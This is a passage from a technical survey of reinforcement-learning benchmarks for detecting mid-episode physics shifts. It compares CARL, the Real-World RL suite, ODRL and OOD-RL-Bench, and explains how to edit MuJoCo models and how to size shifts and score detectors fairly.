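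Returns fell gradually as the rod became very short or very long. For the maximum speed, values below 0.7 times the default were hard, but the difficulty disappeared almost immediately above that. The equations of motion explain most of this threshold. If the speed limit is below about 5.2 radians per second, or 0.65 times the default, a hanging rod can't reach upright even with full torque in the right direction all the way. No policy could do better there, so the low returns are mainly due to the task rather than a brittle policy.

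To measure the optimality gap, the same researchers varied the half-length of the CartPole pole between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained one general policy on 64 lengths, without giving it the current length, and a specialist policy for each length. The general policy scored at least 30 points lower on average than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Pendulum showed a similar but smaller gap. Since the specialists could handle each length, the loss came from using one policy for all of them.

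The LunarLander experiment shows that unfamiliar physics isn't always the most dangerous. Benjamins and colleagues trained policies on gravities drawn from a distribution centred on Mars's gravity, 3.7 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The central 95% of that distribution runs from about 0.9 to 6.5, which includes the Moon's gravity. They tested the policies on Pluto, Earth, Neptune and Jupiter as well. They also raised the penalty for a crash from 100 to 10,000 points so that crashes stood out from clumsy landings.

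Of the four bodies outside the training range, Pluto caused the fewest failures, because weak gravity leaves more time to land. The policies mainly wasted fuel there, apparently bracing for a harder descent. Crashes became more frequent as gravity rose. A detector that raised an alarm on Pluto would be right about the physics, yet it might interrupt a landing that was going to succeed. (Jupiter's gravity, about 24.8, also exceeds the bound of 20 listed in the same paper, so the bounds evidently didn't stop anyone from going past them.)

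When two parameters changed at once, the policies performed worst with extreme pole lengths and long intervals between actions. A policy with no access to the context did much better when gravity and length varied together, and Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel. That would fit the Pendulum equation, where gravity and length enter the first term only as a ratio. Combining shifts could therefore make a test easier instead of harder.

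### Who sees the context, and when it changes

CARL can append the context to the observation. Benjamins and colleagues made this optional so that researchers can study both policies that receive the true parameters and policies that have to infer them. Policies that received the context learned faster and scored higher in the DeepMind Control walker with varying viscosity, but receiving it made no meaningful difference to average performance in Pendulum with varying length.

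A detector test has to hide the context, or the detector can read the new gravity value and score a perfect AUROC. CARL's default has changed between versions. In version 0.2.0, published as AutoML's *Source code for carl.envs.carl_env*, the constructor hides the context by default, although the comment above it gives the opposite default. The newer interface, documented in AutoML's *carl.envs.carl_env*, splits the observation into "state" and "context" parts, and "context" holds every context feature by default. The safest approach is to pass only the "state" part to the policy and the detector.

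CARL changes the physics between episodes. In version 0.2.0, the reset function selects the next context, writes its values into the simulator and starts a new episode. The step function never changes those values. The newer reference page describes the same reset sequence and lists no method for changing the context during an episode.

In the older code, assigning a new context mid-episode only updates a stored record. A separate function copies that record into the simulator, but it normally runs during a reset, after CARL has replaced the record with the next context in line. Someone who assigned a gravity of 11 at step 200 would get a full episode at 9.8, with the last 300 steps wrongly labelled as anomalous. A good detector would then score an AUROC near 0.5 and look useless. If the context were visible, the policy would also receive a gravity of 11 while the simulator still used 9.8.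 A tester can catch the mistake by running one step from the same state with the same action before and after the assignment and checking whether the result changes.

### The Real-World RL suite

Researchers at Google and DeepMind built the Real-World RL suite to reproduce the problems reinforcement learning faces outside the laboratory. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, observe that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came where a simulator was available or the real environment was quick and cheap to use. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, identify nine obstacles to using it elsewhere, including delays, safety limits and conditions that change over time. The suite adds most of these obstacles to tasks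 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which runs in MuJoCo.

The changing conditions are physics shifts. Each task has its own adjustable parameters, and for each task the researchers varied one of them over four increasingly wide ranges during training. The ranges below are converted to multiples of the default value:

| Task | Adjustable parameters | Varied in training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
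|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length, pole mass, joint damping, slider damping | Pole length | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Walker | Thigh length, torso length, joint damping, contact friction | Thigh length | 1.0–1.1 | 1.0–1.8 | 0.7–2.4 | 0.4–3.1 |
| Quadruped | Shin length, torso density, joint damping, contact friction | Shin length | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–3.2 | 1.0–5.6 | 1.0–8.0 |
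| Humanoid | Joint damping, contact friction, head size | Joint damping | 6–8 | 5–9 | 4–10 | 1–12 |

The levels aren't comparable between tasks, so a tester should report the parameter values. Level 1 changes the cart-pole by at most 10% but multiplies the humanoid's joint damping by at least six. Only the level 4 range includes the humanoid's normal damping.

The Real-World RL suite complements CARL fairly well. It can lengthen a thigh or shin, which isn't possible with CARL's walker and quadruped, and its cart-pole includes damping at the joint and along the track, which Gymnasium's CartPole lacks. Torso density is a convenient parameter for the quadruped because changing it normally scales mass and inertia together. But none of the suite's four tasks lists gravity or motor strength as a parameter.

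A scheduler determines how the parameter changes. It can keep the value constant, draw it uniformly from a range, move it in a random walk, or make it drift up or down until it reaches a limit. In a cyclic schedule, the value drifts in one direction and jumps back when it reaches the limit, which imitates a machine that wears out until someone repairs it. In a saw-wave schedule, the value alternately drifts up and down.

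All eight schedules count time in whole episodes. In Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' cart-pole example, the pole length stays between 0.5 and 3.0, and the suite changes it every episode with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a cyclic schedule, the length increases by about 0.04 per episode on average, so the pole takes roughly 60 episodes to grow from shortest to longest. This is useful for studying policies that adapt slowly, but less so for testing detectors, because no change begins within an episode and neighbouring episodes hardly differ.

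The researchers also tested frozen policies, which they trained on the unaltered tasks with D4PG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that outputs one definite action for each state. D4PG scored about 860 out of 1,000 on the cart-pole, 983 on the walker, 999 on the quadruped and 934 on the humanoid. They then varied each adjustable parameter in turn. Performance changed, and "in many instances" the policy failed completely. They plot these results but don't tabulate the return at each parameter value, so the experiment shows that a physics shift can ruin a good policy but gives no exact threshold.

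Another table in the same paper, easily mistaken for this result, shows D4PG's score at the "easy" setting falling from 860 to 482 on cart-pole and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. Those policies trained under delays, noise, faulty sensors and changing physics all at once, so the losses can't be attributed to physics alone. The test also did not involve moving a frozen policy into a new environment.

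The suite can also make a sensor drop out or get stuck for a number of steps within an episode, so a tester could use the same robot for both sensor faults and physics shifts. At every step, it can check safety limits, such as whether the walker's torso is upright or a quadruped's foot hits the ground too hard. These checks would record when harm occurred, which a tester needs to know to measure buffer time. The suite adds the safety checks to the observation by default, so the tester should switch that off for a policy trained without them.

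### ODRL and two smaller libraries

ODRL, a 2024 benchmark by Lyu and colleagues, addresses off-dynamics reinforcement learning. A policy has plenty of experience from one environment and only a little from a second with different dynamics, and it must perform well in the second. The benchmark includes MuJoCo robots with friction or gravity set to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the nominal value. It also has kinematic shifts, which limit how far some joints can turn, and morphology shifts, which change the size of the limbs.

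ODRL's fixed multiples make results easy to compare across papers, and it includes a plausible fault that CARL's feature lists leave out, a joint that no longer turns fully. But its friction and gravity settings include no shifts between 0.5 and 2 times normal, so they can't be used to find where a detector begins to miss small shifts. The most extreme gravity settings are 0.1 times normal, which is weaker than the Moon's gravity, and 5 times normal, which is about twice Jupiter's.

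Facebook's CartPole belongs to MTEnv, a library for training one policy on many tasks. A list of numbers between −1 and 1 sets the physics, scaling gravity from 4.8 to 14.8 and the cart's mass from 0.5 to 1.5. The code is short enough to check line by line, so the environment is a reasonable place to try a test before moving to a robot.

galilai-group's *Classic-control envs from Gymnasium with physics and visual factor variations* describes wrappers for CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum that can redraw gravity, masses, lengths and torques at every reset. They can also change the colours of the rendered objects, and a tester can choose which of these factors vary. That is useful for detectors that work from camera images. A detector that reacts as strongly to a repainted cart as to a heavier one is responding to appearance, and separate runs for each change would show it. When the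 physics is under test, the colours should stay fixed.

### What the tester has to add

The choice of suite depends mostly on which parameter the tester wants to shift. CARL is the most convenient for gravity and motor strength, and the Real-World RL suite for the length of a leg. The suites are missing much the same parts.

The tester needs the physics to change during an episode, with the robot's position and velocity carried over. The tester also needs a label for every step, recording which physics was in force. CARL 0.2.0 can log the context, but only at resets, so it would miss a change made partway through an episode.

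False alarms can only be measured on clean runs. CARL's older version moves to the next context on its list at every reset, so a tester who wants matched clean runs should keep a second copy of the environment with only the nominal context and give both copies the same random seeds. The nominal values must also match those used in training. These values can differ between libraries even for the same task, as CARL's wider starting range for CartPole shows.

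Finally, neither the policy nor the detector should receive the parameter values, directly or through an extra entry in the observation.

| Suite | Physical parameters | When they change | What the tester must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | Gravity, friction, mass, motor strength, stiffness, damping and some lengths, depending on the task | At each reset | Onset within the episode, step labels, clean runs at nominal values, removal of the context from the observation |
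| Real-World RL suite | Limb and pole lengths, pole mass, torso density, damping, contact friction | Between episodes, on a schedule | Onset within the episode, step labels, clean runs, any gravity or motor shift |
| ODRL | Friction and gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times nominal, joint range, limb size | Fixed within each altered environment | A switch from the nominal to the altered robot that keeps its state, step labels, clean runs, smaller shifts |
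| Facebook's CartPole | Gravity, cart mass, pole mass, push force | With each new task | Onset within the episode, step labels, clean runs, a check that the policy doesn't receive the task's numbers |
| galilai-group's wrappers | Gravity, masses, lengths, torques | At resets | Onset within the episode, step labels, clean runs, fixed colours |

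## Changing the physics in the middle of an episode

A tester can add the missing onset, labels and clean runs to any of these suites with a short loop around the simulator. Changing only the parameter at the onset is harder, but it matters because a detector may react to a side effect of the edit as readily as to the new physics.

### The procedure

The tester first trains the policy in the nominal environment, then freezes the network's weights and any statistics used to rescale its observations. Many training programs rescale each observation by a running mean and variance. If these keep updating during the test, the scaling of the policy's inputs changes as the new physics changes the observations.

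Next, the tester records clean runs and splits them by seed into three sets, for fitting the detector, setting its alarm threshold and measuring false alarms. The number of runs varies widely between studies. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 clean runs per environment and 1,000 altered runs for each type of fault, whereas Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps each, or at most 15,000 transitions in total.

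Each test needs a clean run and a shifted run with the same seed. The last line of the pseudocode adds a dummy switch, which performs the steps of a shift but sets the parameter to the value it already has.

```
rollout(seed, onset, value):
    env.reset(seed)
    set_parameter(env, nominal)
    for t = 1 to 500:
        if t == onset:
            set_parameter(env, value)    # keep position and velocity
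        s = env.observe()
        a = policy(s)
        s_next, reward, ended = env.step(a)
        record(t, s, a, s_next, reward, after_onset = (t >= onset))
        if ended: stop

clean   = rollout(seed, never, none)
onset   = random step between 20% and 80% of the clean run
shifted = rollout(seed, onset, new value)
dummy   = rollout(seed, onset, nominal)
```

The second line of the function is easy to forget. Many simulators keep an edited value after a reset, so without that line every run after the first shifted one would start with the wrong physics. The next section covers how to choose the size of the new value.

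The anomaly label applies to transitions rather than states. The old physics produced the state at the onset of the change, so the first anomalous transition is the one that leads out of that state. A tester who labels states instead will be off by one step, which matters if the detector's delay is only a step or two.

The clean and shifted runs should be identical up to the onset, and any earlier difference is a bug. The usual cause is a shared random number generator. If the policy, the detector and the onset draw from the simulator's generator, an extra draw in one run changes every later draw, so each needs its own generator. After the onset, the two runs diverge because the policy responds to different states. Mittag and colleagues therefore match the runs by time step and accept that the comparison includes the later consequences of the fault.

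In MuJoCo the tester can also copy the simulation at the onset and continue both versions from there. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual describes the simulation as deterministic, so two copies with the same model and the same "integration state" produce identical results. That state includes positions, velocities, time, the internal activation of some actuators, any forces the user has applied, and the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its starting guess. Leaving out the starting guess hardly affects a single step, but in many systems small differences grow exponentially, and the two runs soon separate even if their physics is the same.

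### Editing a MuJoCo model

MuJoCo keeps the description of the robot in one data structure, `mjModel`, and everything that changes over time in another, `mjData`. A physics shift edits only `mjModel`. The fields below come from MuJoCo's listing. A "geom" is one of the simple shapes that make up a body.

| Parameter | Field in `mjModel` | Editing during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | `opt.gravity`, three components | Safe |
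| Contact friction | `geom_friction`, for sliding, spinning and rolling | Safe |
| Mass | `body_mass` | Safe if `mj_setConst` follows |
| Inertia | `body_inertia`, three numbers per body | Safe if `mj_setConst` follows |
| Motor gain | `actuator_gainprm`, plus `actuator_biasprm` for position servos | Mostly safe; servos defined by a damping ratio need `mj_setConst` |
| Size and placement of shapes | `geom_size`, `geom_pos` | Unsafe |

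MuJoCo calculates several constants from the masses when it compiles the model. Editing the masses directly leaves these constants at their old values, so `mj_setConst` is needed to update them. A GitHub user who wanted to randomise masses listed five of these constants. `body_subtreemass` is the mass of a body plus everything attached below it. `dof_M0` is the inertia at each joint in a reference pose, and `dof_invweight0` and `body_invweight0` are inverse measures of inertia in the same pose. `actuator_acc0` is the acceleration that a unit of motor force produces.

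If a tester doubles a robot's masses and inertias without calling the function, gravity acts on the doubled mass, but MuJoCo still uses the old inverse weights to estimate how easily contact forces move the body. The contact between the feet and the floor then has the wrong softness, and the detector may be responding to that error. The function needs a data structure to work in, and giving it a spare one prevents it from disturbing the run in progress.

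A body's three inertia values must satisfy a triangle inequality, meaning none may exceed the sum of the other two. Multiplying all three by the same factor as the mass preserves the inequality.

An off-centre payload also moves the body's centre of mass, which can invalidate two shortcuts that MuJoCo chooses when it compiles the model. MuJoCo skips a coordinate conversion when a body's frame coincides with the frame of its inertia, and it uses a simplified inertia matrix for some bodies. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.11.0, dated July 27, 2026, made `mj_setConst` update the flags for the coordinate conversion and added a setting, `simple="false"`, that turns off the simplified matrix for models whose parameters will change. In older versions, rebuilding the model is safer.

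Changing friction requires no recomputation, but the change can easily have no effect. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of their two friction coefficients. If the foot and the floor both have a coefficient of 1.0 and the tester lowers only the foot's to 0.3, the contact's coefficient is still 1.0 and the robot walks as before. The tester has to lower both values, or give the foot a higher priority so that its coefficient applies. If the model explicitly defines a contact between two shapes, MuJoCo ignores both shapes' values and uses `pair_friction` instead.

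Gymnasium's CartPole has a similar problem. The program adds the masses of the cart and the pole once, when it creates the environment, and its equations use that total instead of the cart's own mass. Doubling the cart's mass later therefore has no effect unless the tester also updates the total. The one-step comparison recommended earlier for CARL catches all of these silent failures if the tester chooses a state where the parameter matters. For friction, that means a state in which the foot is about to slip.

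### When a limb changes length

Changing a link's length is the one common shift that usually requires a new model. A longer shin needs a larger shape, a new position for the foot, a new mass and inertia, and new bounding volumes (the simple boxes and spheres the engine uses to rule out collisions quickly). MuJoCo's manual classifies direct edits to the shapes and their bounds as unsafe.

The better route is to edit the model's source description, `mjSpec`, and compile it again. MuJoCo's *Model Editing* reports that compiling typically takes less than a second. It also describes `mj_recompile`, which updates the model and its data in place and preserves the simulation state, even if the edit adds or removes bodies. This function therefore makes it possible to attach a payload halfway through a run. A rigidly fixed payload adds no joints, so the robot's positions and velocities keep their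 meaning.

Preserving the state also causes the collision described earlier, in which a longer leg ends up below the floor. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, a foot 10 centimetres deep receives an outward acceleration of roughly 250 metres per second squared, about 25 times gravity. The anomaly score jumps for a step or so and then falls back. Any threshold-based detector will have a detection delay of zero, even if it can't distinguish the longer leg from the original once the robot has settled.

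To check for this, the tester can read the depth of every contact just after the switch, plot the average score against the number of steps since onset, and recalculate the results without the first ten steps. If the shift is detectable only in those ten steps, the test has measured a collision. The tester can avoid the collision by making the switch when the foot is high enough to clear the floor at its new length, or by raising the torso by the extra length. In the second case, the matched clean run should get the same lift, so that the lift can't explain a difference between the two runs.

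### The shortcut in OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues avoid editing parameters altogether. Their benchmark lets the simulator compute an ordinary step, enlarges the resulting change of state, and writes the result back into the simulator before the policy acts again:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + (1 + 1.5\sigma)(\tilde{s}_{t+1} - s_t)$$

Here $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$ is the state the nominal physics would have produced, and $\sigma$ is a severity between 0 and 1. At a severity of 0.8, every change is 2.2 times its normal size.

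The method works in any simulator that lets a program overwrite the state, and one number controls its strength. The policy also reacts to the altered motion, which it couldn't do if the researchers had edited a finished recording. They intend the method to imitate a sudden change in effective mass, friction or motor gain, such as new terrain or a new payload might cause.

However, the shortcut only loosely resembles any of those. A heavier payload reduces the acceleration an engine produces and leaves free fall unchanged, whereas the shortcut increases the effects of both the engine and gravity. It also can't represent a weaker motor, because the multiplier never falls below 1.

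The oddest departure is that the cart's position no longer changes at the rate given by its velocity. A cart travelling at 1 metre per second normally moves 0.02 metres in one CartPole step. With a multiplier of 2.2, it moves 0.044 metres, although its recorded velocity at the start of the step is still 1 metre per second. No change in mass, friction or motor strength can cause this mismatch, because velocity is by definition the rate at which position changes. A detector could flag it without a model of forces.

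In CartPole, the shortcut is exactly equivalent to lengthening the time step from 0.02 to 0.044 seconds, because the simulator calculates every change as a rate multiplied by the time step. In LunarLander, the equivalence is only approximate. The closest real fault is probably a control computer that runs at less than half its usual speed. On the CartPole step used earlier, this multiplier changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.33 radians per second, about 170 times the effect of raising gravity to 11.

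LunarLander's leg-contact flags are either 0 or 1, but scaling a change from 0 to 1 would give 2.2, so a tester who copies the method should exclude them. Near the ground, the enlarged movement can also put a leg below the surface and produce the same spike as a lengthened limb.

Danesh and Fern use a comparable shortcut for wind. In tasks with discrete actions, they replace some of the left or right actions with no action and strengthen the actions that go with the wind. A coasting lander would then be unaffected, whereas real wind would push it constantly.

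### The null run

The same study shows that a detector can score well when there is no fault to detect. Mittag and colleagues took clean LunarLander runs, labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous, and calculated the AUROC. A detector should score about 0.5 on this test, which they call a null run. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, scored 0.812. Five others, including PEDM, scored between about 0.64 and 0.68.

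Their scores evidently rise late in every episode, perhaps because landing involves contacts and engine corrections that are rare earlier. A tester who compares the steps after the onset with those before it would count that rise as detection. By contrast, a detector based on the estimated density of familiar states got 0.376, so its scores tend to fall during a clean run, and an ordinary AUROC would understate how well it detects the change.

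An extreme case is a detector whose score is the step number. Every step after the onset then scores higher than every step before it, so the AUROC within each run is 1.0, even if the onset is drawn at random.

Comparing each shifted run with its matched clean run does help. Mittag and colleagues treat the shifted run's scores after the onset as anomalous and the clean run's scores at the same time steps as normal. The clock then scores exactly 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's average score across all their faults dropped from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while PEDM's dropped only from 0.935 to 0.874.

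Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the null AUROC from the ordinary one and adds 0.5. For PEDM this gives an average between 0.75 and 0.80, well below the matched figure, so the two corrections aren't interchangeable. They treat the subtraction as a diagnostic and rank detectors by the matched score, which seems right because matching compares actual scores.

### What OOD-RL-Bench found

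The experiment used a single LunarLander policy, a deep Q-network (a network that estimates the value of each action) with an average return of about 230. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors on the 30 clean runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166, in episodes of at most 500 steps.

Five faults altered the recorded observations after the run had finished. Random noise, missing readings and readings shuffled over time were almost trivial to detect, with a best AUROC of at least 0.998 for each. A sudden displacement of all the readings gave 0.997. Delayed readings were much harder to detect, at 0.697.

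The other four acted on the simulator during the run. Besides constant scaling, the researchers tested scaling that grew over 200 steps, scaling applied only on steps when the policy fired the main engine, and an engine command that increasingly stuck. The table shows average delays in steps, and 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Highest AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay | AUROC of that detector |
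|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scaling | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297 | 27 (time-series statistics) | 0.899 |
| Gradual scaling | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326 | 81 (time-series statistics) | 0.799 |
| Scaling only with the main engine | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334 | 146 (CUSUM) | 0.470 |
| Stuck engine command | 0.919 (state density) | 45 | 32 (distance from the average state) | 0.889 |

PEDM ranked the steps best in all three scaling tests but was nearly useless as an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score on held-out clean data, so one unusual clean step could raise the threshold for the whole test. For constant scaling, the detector based on time-series statistics looks like the better practical choice, since its AUROC was 0.028 lower but it raised its first alarm about 270 steps sooner. The CUSUM result for the main-engine fault is less trustworthy. Its AUROC was below 0.5, so its scores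 were, if anything, lower than on clean runs, and its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

The drop from 0.927 to 0.636 may come partly from the labels. When scaling applies only to the main engine, steps after the onset that don't use that engine follow the nominal physics but still count as anomalous. If the policy fired the engine on a fraction $p$ of the steps after the onset, a detector that detected every altered step and scored the rest at chance would reach an AUROC of $0.5 + p/2$. An AUROC of 0.636 would correspond to a $p$ of about 27%. A tester who shifts a single actuator should therefore record when the policy uses it and report those steps separately.

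The AUROC of 0.927 also depends on a large multiplier. It matches the result that Mittag and colleagues list for PEDM at a severity of 0.8, where each changed parameter is 2.2 times its normal value. At severities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the AUROC was 0.882, 0.826 and 0.714. At 0.1, where each changed parameter is 15% larger than normal, it was 0.608.

All these numbers come from one policy in one environment, and Mittag and colleagues describe the live faults as proxies specific to LunarLander. The results are good evidence that accurate ranking and fast alarms do not always occur together, but weak evidence about how well any of these detectors would detect a heavier payload.

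### Other errors and how to catch them

If every shift begins at step 166, a detector that always raises an alarm at step 166 has no delay and no false alarms in the shifted runs. Tuning a window length or a threshold on runs with the same onset can unintentionally make a detector behave more like this. Clean runs reveal the problem, because the alarm comes at the same step there. A fixed onset also tends to place the shift in the same phase of the robot's task, such as the last part of a descent, so the result may not hold for other phases. Random onsets fix both problems, and plotting the delay against the onset shows whether the phase matters.

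Some episodes end before the planned shift, as when a lander touches down at step 140 and the shift was set for step 166. Such a run has no anomalous steps, so its AUROC is undefined, and a program that counts missed shifts as the longest possible delay will penalize the detector for a shift that never happened. Discarding these runs leaves a sample of unusually long episodes. The pseudocode avoids most such cases by using the length of the matched clean run to draw the onset, but the tester should still report how many runs reached the onset and how many steps followed it. Fixed-length recordings also need checking, because resetting the environment to fill the remaining steps adds a second descent.

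If the observation includes the current gravity, that entry never varies in the clean runs. A detector that scales each variable by its normal spread can then treat even a change from 9.8 to 9.801 as extreme. A near-perfect AUROC for a shift far too small to matter is a sign of this problem. To check for it, the tester can put the simulator in one fixed state and confirm that the observation is identical under the old and new values before any step takes place. Another good test is to change the friction while the robot is in mid-air, because the score shouldn't change until the robot lands.

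**Side effects of the switch.** The dummy switch runs all the code for the shift, including any recompilation, but leaves the physics unchanged. Its record should match the clean run exactly. A difference that starts at the onset suggests that the code had a side effect, such as losing the solver's starting guess, clearing an actuator's memory or drawing an extra random number. Recomputing MuJoCo's constants can also change their last digits, which makes the two runs diverge slowly. In that case, the tester should score the dummy run against the clean one and check that the matched AUROC stays near 0.5.

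The dummy switch and the null run catch different errors. The null run doesn't edit the simulator, so it can reveal scores that rise with time but not a faulty edit. The dummy switch tests the edit but can't reveal a problem that depends on the new value. For example, recompiling a leg at its old length won't push it into the floor, so a length shift also needs the check on contact depth.

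## Choosing how large the shift should be

The size of the shift can determine the result of a test in advance. Almost any detector will flag a robot that falls over ten steps after the onset, and none will flag a change in gravity from 9.8 to 9.81 m/s². Researchers have chosen the size in several ways, and a published AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which one they used.

### Fixed multiples of the nominal value

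The simplest method is to multiply each parameter by the same few factors, as ODRL does with friction and gravity. This requires no trained policy, and anyone can repeat it exactly. However, equal factors don't have equal effects. On the CartPole step worked through earlier, a 10% stronger push changed the pole's motion about eighteen times as much as 10% stronger gravity. A detector could therefore catch every 10% shift in the push but miss every 10% shift in gravity.

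Some factors come from work on real robots. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for training policies that tolerate disturbances, takes its Hopper ranges from OmniH2O, a humanoid control project. Link masses vary between 0.81 and 1.17 times nominal, motor strength between 0.84 and 1.14, and friction between 0.38 and 1.06. For Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a target, the library uses much wider ranges from Peng and colleagues, with link masses between 0.03 and 32 times nominal and joint damping between 0.02 and 1,800 times. The library draws these factors log-uniformly, so halving a value is as likely as doubling it. Only about one in twenty Pusher draws for link mass would fall inside Hopper's range.

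Ranges like these are easier to defend as realistic than round numbers, but engineers often use them in training so that the policy learns to handle the variation. If a policy was trained on link masses from 0.81 to 1.17, a mass of 1.1 is not a shift, and the test has to use masses outside that range.

### Keeping only the versions where the policy fails

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro started with a wide range of multiples of the nominal parameter values in 2021, when they knew of no existing benchmark for this problem. In CartPole, they varied gravity, push force, cart mass, pole mass and pole length from a tenth to ten times nominal. Each parameter had 18 altered values, all at most half or at least twice nominal. In Pendulum, they used eight values from a twentieth to twenty times nominal for gravity, mass, length, maximum speed and maximum torque. They ran the trained policy in every version,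 kept those where it failed, and tested their three uncertainty-based detectors on them.

This filter ensures that an alarm would have been useful in every case it keeps. But it discards the cases where the policy still succeeds, so the test can't measure whether a detector interrupts a policy needlessly. It also favors uncertainty-based detectors, because they react to unfamiliar states and a failing policy often reaches such states.

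A policy can also fail because the shift made the task impossible, not because the policy was brittle. To swing up a hanging rod in Pendulum at gravity 50, a policy would need a speed of about 16 radians per second near the bottom, even with full motor torque all the way up, but the simulator limits the speed to 8. By the same calculation, no policy can swing up a hanging rod at gravities above about 16.5, so this swing-up is impossible at all four raised gravities in the grid (20, 50, 100 and 200).

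The table shows some of the results, with the best and the average AUROC over five trials.

| Detector | Altered version | Best trial | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | CartPole, pole length × 4 | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.064 |
| DropConnect | CartPole, pole length × 4 | 0.987 | 0.880 | 0.089 |
| DropConnect | CartPole, gravity × 8 | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.112 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | CartPole, push force × 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.049 |
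| Monte Carlo dropout | Pendulum, gravity × 5 | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.060 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Pendulum, mass × 5 | 0.726 | 0.684 | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | Pendulum, length × 0.1 | 0.619 | 0.602 | 0.014 |

The headline result is an AUROC of 0.993, which the ensemble reached in one of five trials with the pole length set to 2 instead of 0.5. The other four trials scored between 0.826 and 0.870, and the mean of all five was 0.883. The detector misranks 0.7% of pairs of steps at an AUROC of 0.993 and 11.7% at the mean. Someone who trains and deploys a single ensemble should expect an AUROC close to the mean.

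Reporting the best trial also favours inconsistent detectors. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That adds about 0.13 to the score of a detector with a standard deviation of 0.112, but only 0.016 for one with a standard deviation of 0.014. In the table, DropConnect at eightfold gravity almost matches the ensemble's best score, although its mean is 0.06 lower. In Pendulum, the gravity shift has a slightly higher best score than the mass shift but a lower mean. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro give all five trials in an appendix, so readers can check this. But for the two physics tasks they give scores for only two to four settings per detector, too few to show how large a shift must be before it is detected.

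Detection on Pendulum was surprisingly weak for such an extreme change. Even in the best trial, dropout's uncertainty exceeded its alarm threshold midway through normal episodes. One likely reason for the weak result is that the rod passes through every angle during training and the simulator limits its speed, so even fivefold gravity can hardly produce a state unlike those seen in training. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suggest that the training algorithm may matter too, since they used a different one for Pendulum than for CartPole.

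Researchers have since replaced most of this design. They now usually start the shift partway through an episode and include prediction-error detectors, which can respond to new physics in familiar states.

### Shifts that hurt the policy without toppling it

Danesh and Fern, also in 2021, used almost the opposite filter. They avoided changes that made the policy fall or crash soon after onset, because such failures are trivial to detect and leave no chance to test an early warning. They ran pilot tests with each trained policy to find suitable sizes.

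In the four Bullet robots, the resulting gravity lies between 9.8 and 10.5, at most about 7% above nominal. The motor changes are much larger. Ant's motors become 1.5 times as strong, while those of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D drop to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.35 times their normal strength.

The table compares the average return in normal runs with the return under shifted gravity. The last two columns give the average AUROC on a 100-point scale for four kinds of prediction model, first for sensor faults and then for dynamics shifts (gravity, wind in either direction, and altered body or motor parameters).

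| Environment | Gravity range | Normal return | Return with gravity shift | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, dynamics shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 10–11 | −78.7 | −107.2 | 94.8 | 83.2 |
| CartPole | 9–11 | 500 | 405 | 92.8 | 80.8 |
| LunarLander | 9–10 | 214 | 101 | 92.2 | 79.9 |
| Ant | 9.8–10.5 | 3,297 | 1,955 | 95.8 | 77.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 9.8–10.5 | 2,821 | 2,037 | 93.5 | 80.5 |
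| Hopper | 9.8–10.5 | 2,678 | 1,474 | 94.8 | 78.7 |
| Walker2D | 9.8–10.5 | 2,241 | 1,513 | 92.6 | 80.5 |

The dynamics shifts generally lowered the return more than the sensor faults did, but the detectors were worse at distinguishing them from normal running. In Ant, the sensor faults lowered the return by about 34% on average and the dynamics shifts by about 39%, but the AUROC was 95.8 for the sensor faults and 77.2 for the dynamics shifts. A tester who looked only at AUROC might have thought the dynamics shifts were the milder problem.

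The exact figures should be read with some caution because the gravity ranges include or begin at the nominal 9.8 in most environments. If values were drawn uniformly, about one in seven gravity runs on the Bullet robots used a value below 9.9. Those runs count as anomalous even though gravity barely changed, which lowers the AUROC for reasons unrelated to the detector.

The losses are also suspiciously similar. All eight faults reduced Ant's return by 33% to 41%, whether the fault was a dead sensor, wind or stronger motors. The pilot tests may have equalised the losses, or switching environments may itself have reduced the return. Switching to an environment with unchanged physics would distinguish the two explanations, but Danesh and Fern don't report doing this.

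The short delays that Danesh and Fern report are weak evidence of early warning. For dynamics shifts, the average delay was between about 5 and 7 steps, but the detectors also raised alarms on 10% to 18% of normal steps. An alarm that fired at random on 12% of steps would come after about 7 steps on average, and the detectors for Ant took 5.7 steps at that false alarm rate. The evidence is weak even though real false alarms tend to cluster, which makes the wait for the next one longer. Danesh and Fern say that false alarm rates must fall by orders of magnitude.

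Pilot tuning suits a monitor, which has to act before the crash, but the sizes are chosen for one policy, and a more fragile policy might collapse at the same values. Danesh and Fern's scoring also compared steps before and after the onset in the same run, so their AUROCs may include the drift over time that OOD-RL-Bench later removed by using matched clean runs.

### Random combinations of resized bodies

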